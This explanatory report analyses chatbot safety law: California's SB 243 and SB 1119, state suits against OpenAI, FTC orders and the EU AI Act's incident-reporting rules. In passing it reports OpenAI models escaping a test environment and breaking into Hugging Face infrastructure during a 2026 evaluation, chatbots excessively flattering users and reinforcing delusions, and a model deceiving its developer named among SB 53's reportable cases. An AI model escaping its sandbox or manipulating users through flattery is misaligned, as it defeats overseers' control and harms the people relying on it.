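SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to *operators*, the companies that offer companion chatbots to users in California. According to the text in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an operator may not let its chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline, and the operator must publish its details online. These rules protect adults as well as children.

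Operators must also tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and warn that such chatbots may not suit some minors. When operators know a user is a minor, they must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions.

A referral alone is a fairly weak safeguard. SB 243 does not require anyone to review an account that keeps triggering referrals. The referrals that OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine would have satisfied one part of the law, although his family could still have argued that the company's protocol failed to prevent harmful content.

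From 1 July 2027, operators must report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals their chatbots made in the previous calendar year and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from the reports, which should give outsiders their first regular figures on the subject.

The figures will be hard to interpret, though. Suppose two chatbots each have 10,000 conversations that call for a referral. The first gives a referral in 9,000 of them and in 1,000 harmless conversations. The second gives a referral in only 3,000 of them and in 7,000 harmless ones. Both companies would report 10,000 referrals. SB 243 also limits the report to the listed items, so a company that measured its missed cases would need to publish that number somewhere else if it wanted to share it.

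People injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law names no agency to enforce it, so enforcement depends largely on injured users discovering that a company broke the rules.

### What SB 1119 requires

In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, an earlier bill on children and chatbots. In a veto message quoted by the California Legislature, he objected to effectively banning the technology for young people and promised to work on a new bill that would build on SB 243. On 10 September 2026, he signed SB 1119, which lawmakers named Adam's Law after Adam Raine.

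| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Age checks, and the repeal of SB 243's rules for known minors |
| 1 July 2027 | Most duties under SB 1119, and the first yearly reports under SB 243 |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the attorney general's complaint channel and for companies' first tests of whether families can find the safety features |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first audits of existing chatbots |
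| 1 January 2032 | Audits for companies with revenue under $500 million |

From January to June 2027, SB 243's three-hour reminders for minors will no longer be compulsory, and the requirements replacing them will not yet have taken effect. SB 243's suicide protocol will remain in force throughout. Most companies will probably keep their existing reminders, but a child whom a company failed to remind during those months could not rely on either rule.

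The enacted text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires operators to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. Eichen and Leong explain that most apps will get an age bracket from the phone's operating system, which collects the user's age when someone sets up an account. A child who borrows a parent's phone could therefore pass as an adult. If a company cannot get the age bracket, for instance because someone uses the chatbot in a web browser, it must meet a stricter standard. Under proposed regulations for that standard, a user's own statement of age would not be enough. The regulations would allow methods such as facial analysis and government identification, which are more reliable but also collect sensitive data from adults.

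A company that excludes minors must do little more than check ages and explain how it does so. The other duties apply to companies that admit minors.

**Risk assessment.** Before it offers a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must document a risk assessment for children. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. It must summarise the test results for each harm and explain the methods. The company must take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice, which is a useful requirement because standard test questions resemble real conversations poorly. The company must publish a general child safety policy, but not the assessment itself.

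**Crisis support.** The company must refer children to crisis services when needed. If it determines that a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, it must notify a linked parent as soon as practicable (unless this would put the child at risk of serious harm), give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, or do both. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that companies will have to alert parents, but the enacted text lets them provide the crisis line instead.

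The meaning of "determines" could become important in court. If a classifier's score counts as a determination, a company with hundreds of high scores for one child would have to act. If only a human decision counts, a company could avoid the duty by never having anyone review the scores. The first reading fits the law's purpose much better, but it would make companies act on many false alarms unless they set a high threshold.

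**Default settings.** By default, a child's account must turn off memory of past conversations and push notifications, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. A company may turn memory on by default for users aged 16 and 17 if it has effective controls against the risks of memory. The two-hour limit covers all of one company's chatbots, but a teenager could continue on another company's service.

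**Behaviour.** Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, flattering a child excessively or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. The chatbot also must not discourage children from taking breaks. These rules would prohibit much of what Meta's internal standards allowed. They would also make excessive flattery of children a legal problem, whereas OpenAI had treated flattery as a fault to correct under its own Model Spec.

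**Incident reports.** SB 1119 requires the company to let anyone, including people without an account, report a child safety incident. The attorney general will open a separate channel for complaints. The law sets no deadline for reading or answering reports, and does not expressly require the company to repair faults they reveal. Microsoft's 2022 standard was stricter and required written procedures for reviewing reports and scheduling repairs.

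If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable. It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, which could make it somewhat easier for families to obtain evidence. The company does not have to report the death to any authority.

### What lawmakers removed

The bill was stricter before its final amendments. Lawmakers removed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of the listed harms to minors, as shown by the earlier drafts and deletions reproduced in CalMatters (2026).

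| Subject | Earlier drafts | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| General duty of care | Yes | No |
| Risk assessment | Every year, using data from actual use among other evidence | Before each new or substantially modified chatbot, with no mention of data from actual use |
| Notice to a linked parent | Within 12 hours if the company knew, or should have known, of conversations about suicide or self-harm | As soon as practicable after the company determines that a threat is imminent, or a crisis-line connection instead |
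| Death or serious self-harm | Report to local authorities and the attorney general | Notice to a parent, and preservation of records |
| Audit report | Full report to the attorney general automatically, with a redacted copy online | Summary to the attorney general and a shorter one online; full report only for cause |
| Incident reports | Public summaries of substantiated reports | No public summaries |
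| Private lawsuits | Punitive damages available | Actual damages, with no mention of punitive damages |

The change to the risk assessment weakens monitoring most. An annual assessment based on actual use would have made a company study its product even if the product had not changed. Under the enacted law, a chatbot could run for two years without a new assessment while its users found new and dangerous ways to use it. But a company that updates its chatbot every month may now have to assess it more than once a year.

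The general duty would have helped with faults that nobody thought to list. Families could have argued that the whole product was unreasonably dangerous, without showing that the company broke a specific rule. Companies can fairly object that such a broad duty gives them little guidance. Families can still bring negligence and product liability claims under other laws, because SB 1119 does not replace those laws.

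Many of these deletions appear to come from the last amendments, which LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026) dates to 28 August, three days before the bill's final votes. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had contacted Newsom's side before the vote, but that it was unclear whether he had any part in the changes. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men had spoken directly that week.

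### Which updates count as a substantial modification

SB 1119 defines a substantial modification as "a new version, new release, or other update" that materially changes how a chatbot functions or performs. This could mean every new version or only those that make a material change. The second reading seems more natural because companies may give a new version number to a trivial repair. The table applies the second reading to some typical updates.

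| Update | Does it need a new assessment? |
|---|---|
| A new model replaces the old one, as GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o | Almost certainly |
| The chatbot starts to remember past conversations | Almost certainly |
| Engineers change the threshold of a self-harm classifier | Probably, if it changes how the chatbot treats children in crisis |
| Engineers reword the system prompt | It depends on the effect, which can be large, as with the instructions that led Grok to praise Hitler |
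| Engineers repair the payment page | No |

OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT more flattering, is a harder case. Without a test for flattery, the company might have decided in good faith that the change was not material. A company may therefore have to do much of the assessment to find out whether it needs one. A series of small updates could also go unassessed, even if their combined effect were material.

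One practical answer is to run the same child safety tests on every update and do a full assessment when the results change noticeably. Such tests can detect common faults. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, a company needs about 2,300 independent conversations with each version. For a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000, it needs about 235,000 with each. The tests could therefore miss a doubling of rare harms, which is another reason to regret the loss of the annual assessment.

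The definition could also slow repairs, because a retrained model that corrects a dangerous fault is probably a substantial modification and the law has no exception for emergencies. A company could switch off the faulty feature while it assesses the new model, or return to a version it has already assessed. Either step might also count as a substantial modification, but a prosecutor seems very unlikely to punish a company for making its chatbot safer without first assessing the change.

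### Audits and penalties

Independent auditors must examine each company's compliance every two years, and also before a substantial modification if the company's own assessment shows a greater risk to children. Much like ISO auditors, they check whether the company has suitable policies and follows them, but they also describe how the company tested its safeguards.

SB 1119 contains two versions of the audit rules, and which one applies depends on another bill, AB 1405. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the bill became law on 9 September 2026, so the second version should apply. That version leaves out several detailed rules, including a ban on tying an auditor's pay to the result and a requirement that the lead auditor sign under penalty of perjury. AB 1405 has its own independence rules for auditors on a new state register, but the state has until 1 January 2029 to create the register.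 The first audits are due the same day, so some auditors may finish their audits before they can register.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A company that negligently failed to provide crisis support to 20,000 children could face a penalty of up to $100 million. The attorney general can also ask a court to order changes to the product.

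Under SB 1119, children who suffer actual harm can sue, or their parents can sue for them, but only over crisis support, safeguards, default settings, AI notices and prohibited behaviour. They cannot sue over a skipped risk assessment or the lack of an incident-reporting channel. Claims for emotional harm require serious distress. SB 1119 has no minimum award like SB 243's $1,000, so a family with a real but modest injury may struggle to find a lawyer willing to take the case.

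### Objections from industry and child advocates

According to an analysis for the California Assembly, business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the June version unless it was amended, because they considered its obligations too prescriptive and burdensome. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected to the overlap with SB 243, and American Innovators Network argued that the costs would fall disproportionately on startups.

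Lawmakers answered some of these objections by repealing SB 243's rules for known minors and postponing audits for companies with revenue under $500 million. But harm to a child does not depend on the company's revenue, and a small company's emotionally intense characters may be riskier than a large company's homework helper. The postponement is easier to defend because small companies must still carry out risk assessments.

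The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego argued that a companion bill, AB 2023, did not go far enough, according to another analysis for the California Assembly. The final amendments to SB 1119 probably strengthened that objection. SB 1119 still leaves companies to assess their own products and to decide whether an update is significant. It also withholds the full audit reports from parents.

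OpenAI supported the bill and, in a letter to Newsom, praised lawmakers for preserving responsible uses of memory, a feature that earlier drafts had restricted more tightly. In January 2026, it had joined Common Sense Media to support a single ballot measure in place of two competing ones (Common Sense Media, 2026). OpenAI's support shows that at least one large company considers the rules workable. It is weaker evidence that the rules are strict enough, since OpenAI already had parental controls and can afford audits more easily than most competitors.

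### The attorneys general's letter of December 2025

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Character.AI, about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce delusions. The attorneys general asked for recall procedures, published timelines for detecting and responding to harmful outputs, and direct notices to users exposed to them, which they compared to the notices companies send after a data breach. They also asked for independent audits whose authors could publish their findings without the company's approval.

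On these points the letter goes further than SB 1119. A direct notice would have been useful after the ChatGPT update of April 2025, but it would be harder to target than a data breach notice. A company can usually list the accounts whose passwords leaked. To find everyone who received harmful flattery, it must search private conversations with an imperfect classifier, so some people would get an alarming message about a harmless chat.

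The letter let companies choose their own response times, but publishing those times would let outsiders check whether repairs met them. The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to the measures by 16 January 2026 and warned them that they might be breaking existing state laws. The letter created no new duties, so a company could refuse until a state won a lawsuit against it or the two sides settled.

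### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. CP24's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it’s hurting kids* (2026) reports that the suits rely on state consumer protection laws. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks adequately. They also allege that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be too agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. No court has ruled on these allegations.

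The deception theory largely avoids the question of causation, a major difficulty in the Raine case. A state can generally focus on what the company told the public, what it knew, and whether the difference would matter to an ordinary consumer. For example, a parent might reasonably want to know that safeguards weaken in long conversations before letting a child use ChatGPT every evening.

OpenAI's August 2025 admission about long conversations suggests that it knew of the problem, but also makes it harder to argue that the company hid the problem afterwards. Much may depend on whether ordinary users saw the admission, because few parents read a company's technical posts. OpenAI could also argue that general statements about safety are too vague to mislead anyone.

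State lawyers have used this approach successfully before. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer story, reports that similar claims won $942 million from Meta. But a law against deception is an indirect way to repair a chatbot, because a company can sometimes comply by making more modest claims without changing the product. The states are therefore also asking the courts to order changes to ChatGPT and stronger protections for users. Some of their demands, such as limits on developing AI models that improve themselves, go well beyond consumer safety.

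OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would work with experts on further safeguards. It mentioned parental controls and break reminders, acknowledged that no system can be perfect, and called for industry-wide rules. The reply is a stronger answer to the charge that OpenAI neglected children than to the charge that it misled their parents. "Industry-leading" is itself a safety claim, and the states could test it against evidence such as Common Sense Media's finding that some parental alerts arrived late or not at all.

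### How the FTC imposes monitoring on one company

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation, but it can obtain an order that legally requires the company to follow good practices, often for many years.

The clearest example for AI is the FTC's 2023 case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to identify suspected shoplifters. The system compared customers' faces with a database of images, many of poor quality, and alerted staff to apparent matches. Staff followed customers, searched them or called the police, sometimes because of a false match. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

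The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested its facial recognition system's accuracy before using it and had not tracked false matches afterwards. One image produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle, within five days. No one could have visited all those stores in that time, so even a brief look at the records would have revealed the fault. Rite Aid settled but disputed the allegations, and said it had used the technology only in a limited number of stores.

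The settlement banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. If it later used any automated biometric security system, it had to assess the risks first, test the system regularly for errors and bias, and train its staff. It also had to notify people when it added them to a database or acted against them because of a match, and investigate their complaints. If it could not control the risks, it had to stop using the system.

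These terms cover every step from detection to notice, and include a duty to switch the system off, which SB 1119 lacks. But they came too late for the customers, because Rite Aid started using the system 11 years before the settlement and stopped more than three years before it. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so the monitoring programme was never really tested.

In September 2025 the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their companion chatbots on children before and after release. The companies had to answer, but because the inquiry was a study rather than an enforcement case, it could not itself make them change a product. The FTC had published no findings by January 2026. Such studies can take years. The agency sent similar orders to social media companies in December 2020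 and published its report in September 2024.

### SB 53 and federal pre-emption

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but few consumer harms qualify. The law mainly covers catastrophes, defined by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers deaths and injuries that result from stolen model weights or from loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Developers would not normally have to report a teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, or a model that flatters users in a million answers.

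A federal law could override, or *pre-empt*, the states' rules. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. The order also called for federal legislation that would override many state AI laws but not those on child safety. Such an exemption would probably protect SB 1119, but the parts of SB 243 that cover suicidal adults would be more likely to be overridden.

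## The EU AI Act's rules on monitoring and incident reports

Under California's SB 1119, a company that knows its chatbot led a child to self-harm or death must tell a parent but need not tell the authorities. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is stricter with some products. Their makers must monitor them after release, repair them and report serious incidents to an authority, which can order a product off the market. Most of these duties do not apply to ordinary chatbots, and makers of the products they do cover have until at least December 2027 to comply.

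The Act's main duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, marking exams and assessing creditworthiness. The second covers AI in products regulated by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. AI in the second group is high-risk only if it is a safety component (or is itself the product) and an independent body must assess the product.

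### When the duties begin

The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain harmful practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
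| 2 August 2026 | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and the European Commission can enforce the rules on models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex I products |

The postponement covers the classification rules and the duties of providers and deployers, but not Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports. Those two articles have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it is hard to see what they could apply to, because the rules that make a system high-risk are not yet in operation.

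A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. For physical products, the exemption covers every later unit of the same model, so a company could keep selling an unchanged talking toy for years after August 2028. A chatbot would probably lose the exemption sooner, when its maker replaces the underlying AI model. The exemption also gives companies a reason to avoid thorough safety redesigns, which could bring a product under the full rules.

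The amendment also made the template for monitoring plans voluntary, though the plans themselves are still compulsory. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026. The Commission must now publish guidance with the voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first plans are due. Companies gain some freedom to fit the plan to their product, but authorities will find it harder to compare plans.

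### From monitoring to withdrawal

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, for example on accuracy and human oversight. A company that waited for user complaints, as three of the 27 in the *AlphaEval* survey did, would not meet this requirement. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, which authorities can demand but the public does not normally see.

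Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must tell the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend its use. This rule is valuable because a deployer can end the failure for its own customers the same day, even if the provider needs months to repair the model.

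Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and inform distributors and deployers. If the system also presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. The article does not set a number of days for the repair or require the provider to tell people harmed by the fault. A person who uses an AI product privately is not a deployer under the Act, so a notice to deployers may never reach them.

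Reports to authorities have firmer deadlines. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a *serious incident*, which is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

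The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that its system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also sets final deadlines, counted from the day the provider (or, where applicable, the deployer) becomes aware of the incident. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. The table's last column adds those seven days to the provider's deadline.

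| Incident | Provider's report, at the latest | Authority's measures, at the latest |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a *widespread infringement* (roughly, an illegal practice that harms people in several EU countries) | Day 2 | Day 9 |
| Death | Day 10 | Day 17 |
| Any other serious incident | Day 15 | Day 22 |

These deadlines are for reporting to the authority, and a good repair should be faster. OpenAI finished rolling back its flattering ChatGPT update about two days after discovering the fault. A provider can send an incomplete first report and finish it later, so it has little excuse for delaying the report until it understands the cause.

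After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. This rule protects evidence that a company might otherwise overwrite with a new version. It applies to investigations, so it should not prevent an emergency switch-off. A careful engineer would still save a copy of the faulty version before replacing it.

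If the provider does too little, Article 79 lets the national authority order it to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the provider still fails to act, the authority can itself restrict or withdraw the system. Article 82 allows similar orders against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. That power would have been useful in a case like Meta's, where the written rules were the problem, because an authority using it would not have to prove a breach of any written rule.

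The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the authority for many large chatbots. Regulation 2026/1744 gives it sole responsibility for most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and for AI built into very large online platforms. It can inspect offices, demand access to a system or order its withdrawal, and make a company's commitments binding. A company that ignores its orders risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The AI Office must present preliminary findings before it decides that a company has broken the Act, so its cases could take as long as the Commission's investigation of Grok under the Digital Services Act. The detailed procedure was still a draft when the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, commented on it in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

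### The unfinished guidance on serious incidents

What companies must report depends largely on how authorities interpret the definition of a serious incident. The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting form that September and took comments until 7 November. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. None seems to have appeared by early December, so companies have only the draft to work from, and the Commission may still change it.

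The draft interprets parts of the definition broadly. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, an incident or malfunction can be a wrong classification, a marked drop in accuracy, downtime or unexpected behaviour. Indirect causes also count, so if a system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the doctor's role does not excuse the provider from reporting.

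The draft guidance is narrower on fundamental rights. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), a company would report only large-scale infringements. This would spare authorities many individual disputes. But one unfair refusal often looks like an ordinary mistake, and only someone who compares thousands of decisions can see that it is part of a pattern.

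### Does the Act cover an ordinary chatbot?

A general chatbot that answers questions, drafts letters and keeps people company is not high-risk, because none of these purposes appears in Annex III. Its provider therefore doesn't need a monitoring plan under Article 72 or have to send incident reports under Article 73. The provider must still tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, and obey the Act's bans. One ban prohibits exploiting a person's age or disability in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. This could apply to a companion chatbot that pressures lonely teenagers to keep talking, but an authority would have to prove both the exploitation and the likely harm.

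The ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 comes closest to a repair duty for ordinary chatbots. It prohibits systems designed to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers a general system if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must prevent the images and "correct observed or reported misuse", so a provider that ignored victims' reports would risk breaking the law.

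The ban would have covered only part of what Grok did in January 2026. An image of an adult falls under the ban if it exposes intimate parts or shows sexually explicit activity. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, exclude partly nude pictures that show neither. Many of the pictures that caused the scandal showed women in bikinis or underwear, and X could still argue that the ban doesn't cover them.

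**A chatbot that scores loan applicants** is clearly high-risk. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms this for any system that evaluates people's creditworthiness. All the duties apply from 2 December 2027. If a lender repurposes a general chatbot to score applicants, Article 25 makes the lender the provider, so it must write the monitoring plan and report incidents as well as carry out the deployer's duties.

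The chatbot's original developer must then help the lender by sharing known limitations and failure modes and giving it technical access for tests. But the developer has no such duty if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which takes only a sentence in its terms of use. A lender that ignores this restriction would have to monitor a model it knows very little about.

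Monitoring would be slow even with good information. Suppose the chatbot approves 62% of men and 58% of equally creditworthy women (invented figures). To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, the lender needs about 2,350 applications from each group. At 500 a month from each, this takes nearly five months, during which the chatbot turns down about 94 women it would have approved if they were men. The 15-day limit for the report starts only when somebody becomes aware of the problem. A lender that never compares the two groups might never notice the problem, though it would be neglecting its duty to monitor.

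Some financial companies already report incidents under other EU laws. If those reporting duties are equivalent to the AI Act's, the Act requires these companies to report only breaches of fundamental rights, which are the most likely serious incidents for a credit-scoring system.

**A toy with a voice assistant.** Toys come under one of the safety laws in Annex I, but a talking toy is high-risk only if it meets both conditions for Annex I products. Regulation 2026/1744 made this less likely by excluding AI used solely for convenience or for assistance unrelated to safety from the definition of a safety component. The definition still covers AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A voice assistant that tells stories seems to fall under the exclusion, but it could also tell a four-year-old that a detergent capsule is a sweet. If such dangerous advice counts as a failure, nearly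 every talking toy has a safety component, which lawmakers probably did not intend.

A toy counts as high-risk only if it also needs an independent assessment. Toy makers can often assess their own products if they follow the official standards in full. A connected toy may need an independent check of its radio, but checks unrelated to health and safety don't count under the amended Act. Many talking toys will therefore probably avoid the high-risk duties, which will apply to the rest only from 2 August 2028.

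Security reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. Makers of connected products must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, or of a severe security incident, and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that these reports go through a single online platform. A toy maker that learns a hacker is listening to a child through its toy must therefore report it within 24 hours, but the maker may have no duty under the AI Act to report a toy that gives a child dangerous advice. General product safety law, which covers recalls, partly fills that gap.

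| Duty | General chatbot | Loan-scoring chatbot | Talking toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose that it is AI, and obey the bans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring plan and corrective action (Articles 72 and 20) | No | From December 2027 | Only if high-risk, from August 2028 |
| Deployer monitors and suspends use (Article 26) | No | Yes, the lender | Not for families, but possibly for a nursery if the toy is high-risk |
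| Reports of serious incidents with the product (Article 73) | No | From December 2027 | Only if high-risk, from August 2028 |
| Reports of serious incidents with the model (Article 55) | Yes, for the most capable models | Yes, for the most capable models | Yes, for the most capable models |

### Incident reports about the model

The last row of the table covers the developer of the underlying model. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). These duties have applied since August 2025, whether the model runs a chatbot,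 a toy or a bank's software.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". A company that signs its safety and security chapter promises to submit a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Signatories also promise to look for incidents in places such as news reports and social media, and to make it easier for users and other companies to report them.

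*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with Article 55, but it has to show its compliance in some other way and has not promised to meet the Code's deadlines.

If a death like Adam Raine's happened in Europe today, Article 73 would not apply, because ChatGPT is not a high-risk system. But a death is plainly a serious incident, and Article 55 also covers indirect causes, so there is a good argument that OpenAI would have ten days to report it. OpenAI might argue, as it has in the Raines' lawsuit, that ChatGPT did not cause the death. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* points out that the criteria for a serious incident with a model are still partly unspecified. Submitting the Commission's reporting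 form is not an admission of wrongdoing, act legal notes, so companies have one less reason to stay silent.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only the EU and China had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI. California has since done so with SB 53, but that law would not normally cover a death of this kind.

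The first known test of the EU's model rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal security evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident, which did not involve a consumer product, to the AI Office and the public. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

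The Commission has since asked for more details from OpenAI and from Anthropic, which had its own incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. The Commission can demand answers. Its questions suggest that the companies' earlier reports left out some basic facts.

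### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act lets authorities compel repairs but does not compensate anyone. Injured people can seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member countries must put the directive into national law by that date.

The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Because proving this is difficult with complex software, a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. Under the older rules, a manufacturer could often defend itself by showing that the defect did not exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence if the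 defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, including from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

Liability gives companies a financial reason to keep monitoring. Suppose a toy maker learns in March that its voice assistant gives dangerous advice, and a child is hurt in June. The maker cannot escape liability by proving that the assistant behaved well when the parents bought it. It may have a defence if it released a repair in April and the parents never installed it, which is one reason to install safety updates automatically.

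The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so it could apply to both the toy and the general chatbot. The women whom the loan-scoring chatbot turned down would have to rely on discrimination law instead, because neither discrimination nor purely financial loss is enough for a claim under the directive. The directive also does not cover a chatbot put on the market before 9 December, at least until a substantial update makes it legally a new product.

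### Too little protection or too much paperwork?

Critics who want more protection can point to dependence, delusion and worsening depression, the chatbot harms that have caused most of the lawsuits. These develop over weeks and seldom produce a single event that a company could report. For high-risk systems, the Act refers to "serious harm to a person's health" without mentioning mental health. The Code of Practice does mention it, but only for incidents with the most capable models. Even a clearer definition would not help much while Annex III omits companion chatbots. This may change. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Act's advisory forum discussed AI companions as a possible subject for future work.

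However, a duty to report every case of psychological harm would not work. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week show possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, and no authority could examine a report on each of them. Regular figures on how common such signs are, and how the company measured them, would be far more useful, and nobody would have to prove what caused a particular person's illness.

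Enforcement is another concern. Three advocacy groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) wrote an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. Like Belli, they object to relying on companies' self-assessment, and they want the EU to be able to verify what developers declare. This applies to incident reports too, since the AI Office is unlikely to notice that a report is missing if it does not know one was due.

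Companies mostly complain about vague terms and duplicate work. DLA Piper says industry has broadly criticized the definition of a serious incident, much of which the Act doesn't explain. Regulation 2026/1744 states that late standards made compliance more burdensome than expected. A single hack of a talking toy could require a security report within 24 hours, a data protection notice within 72 hours and, if the toy is high-risk, an AI Act report within 15 days. Each would go to a different authority, which would ask somewhat different questions.

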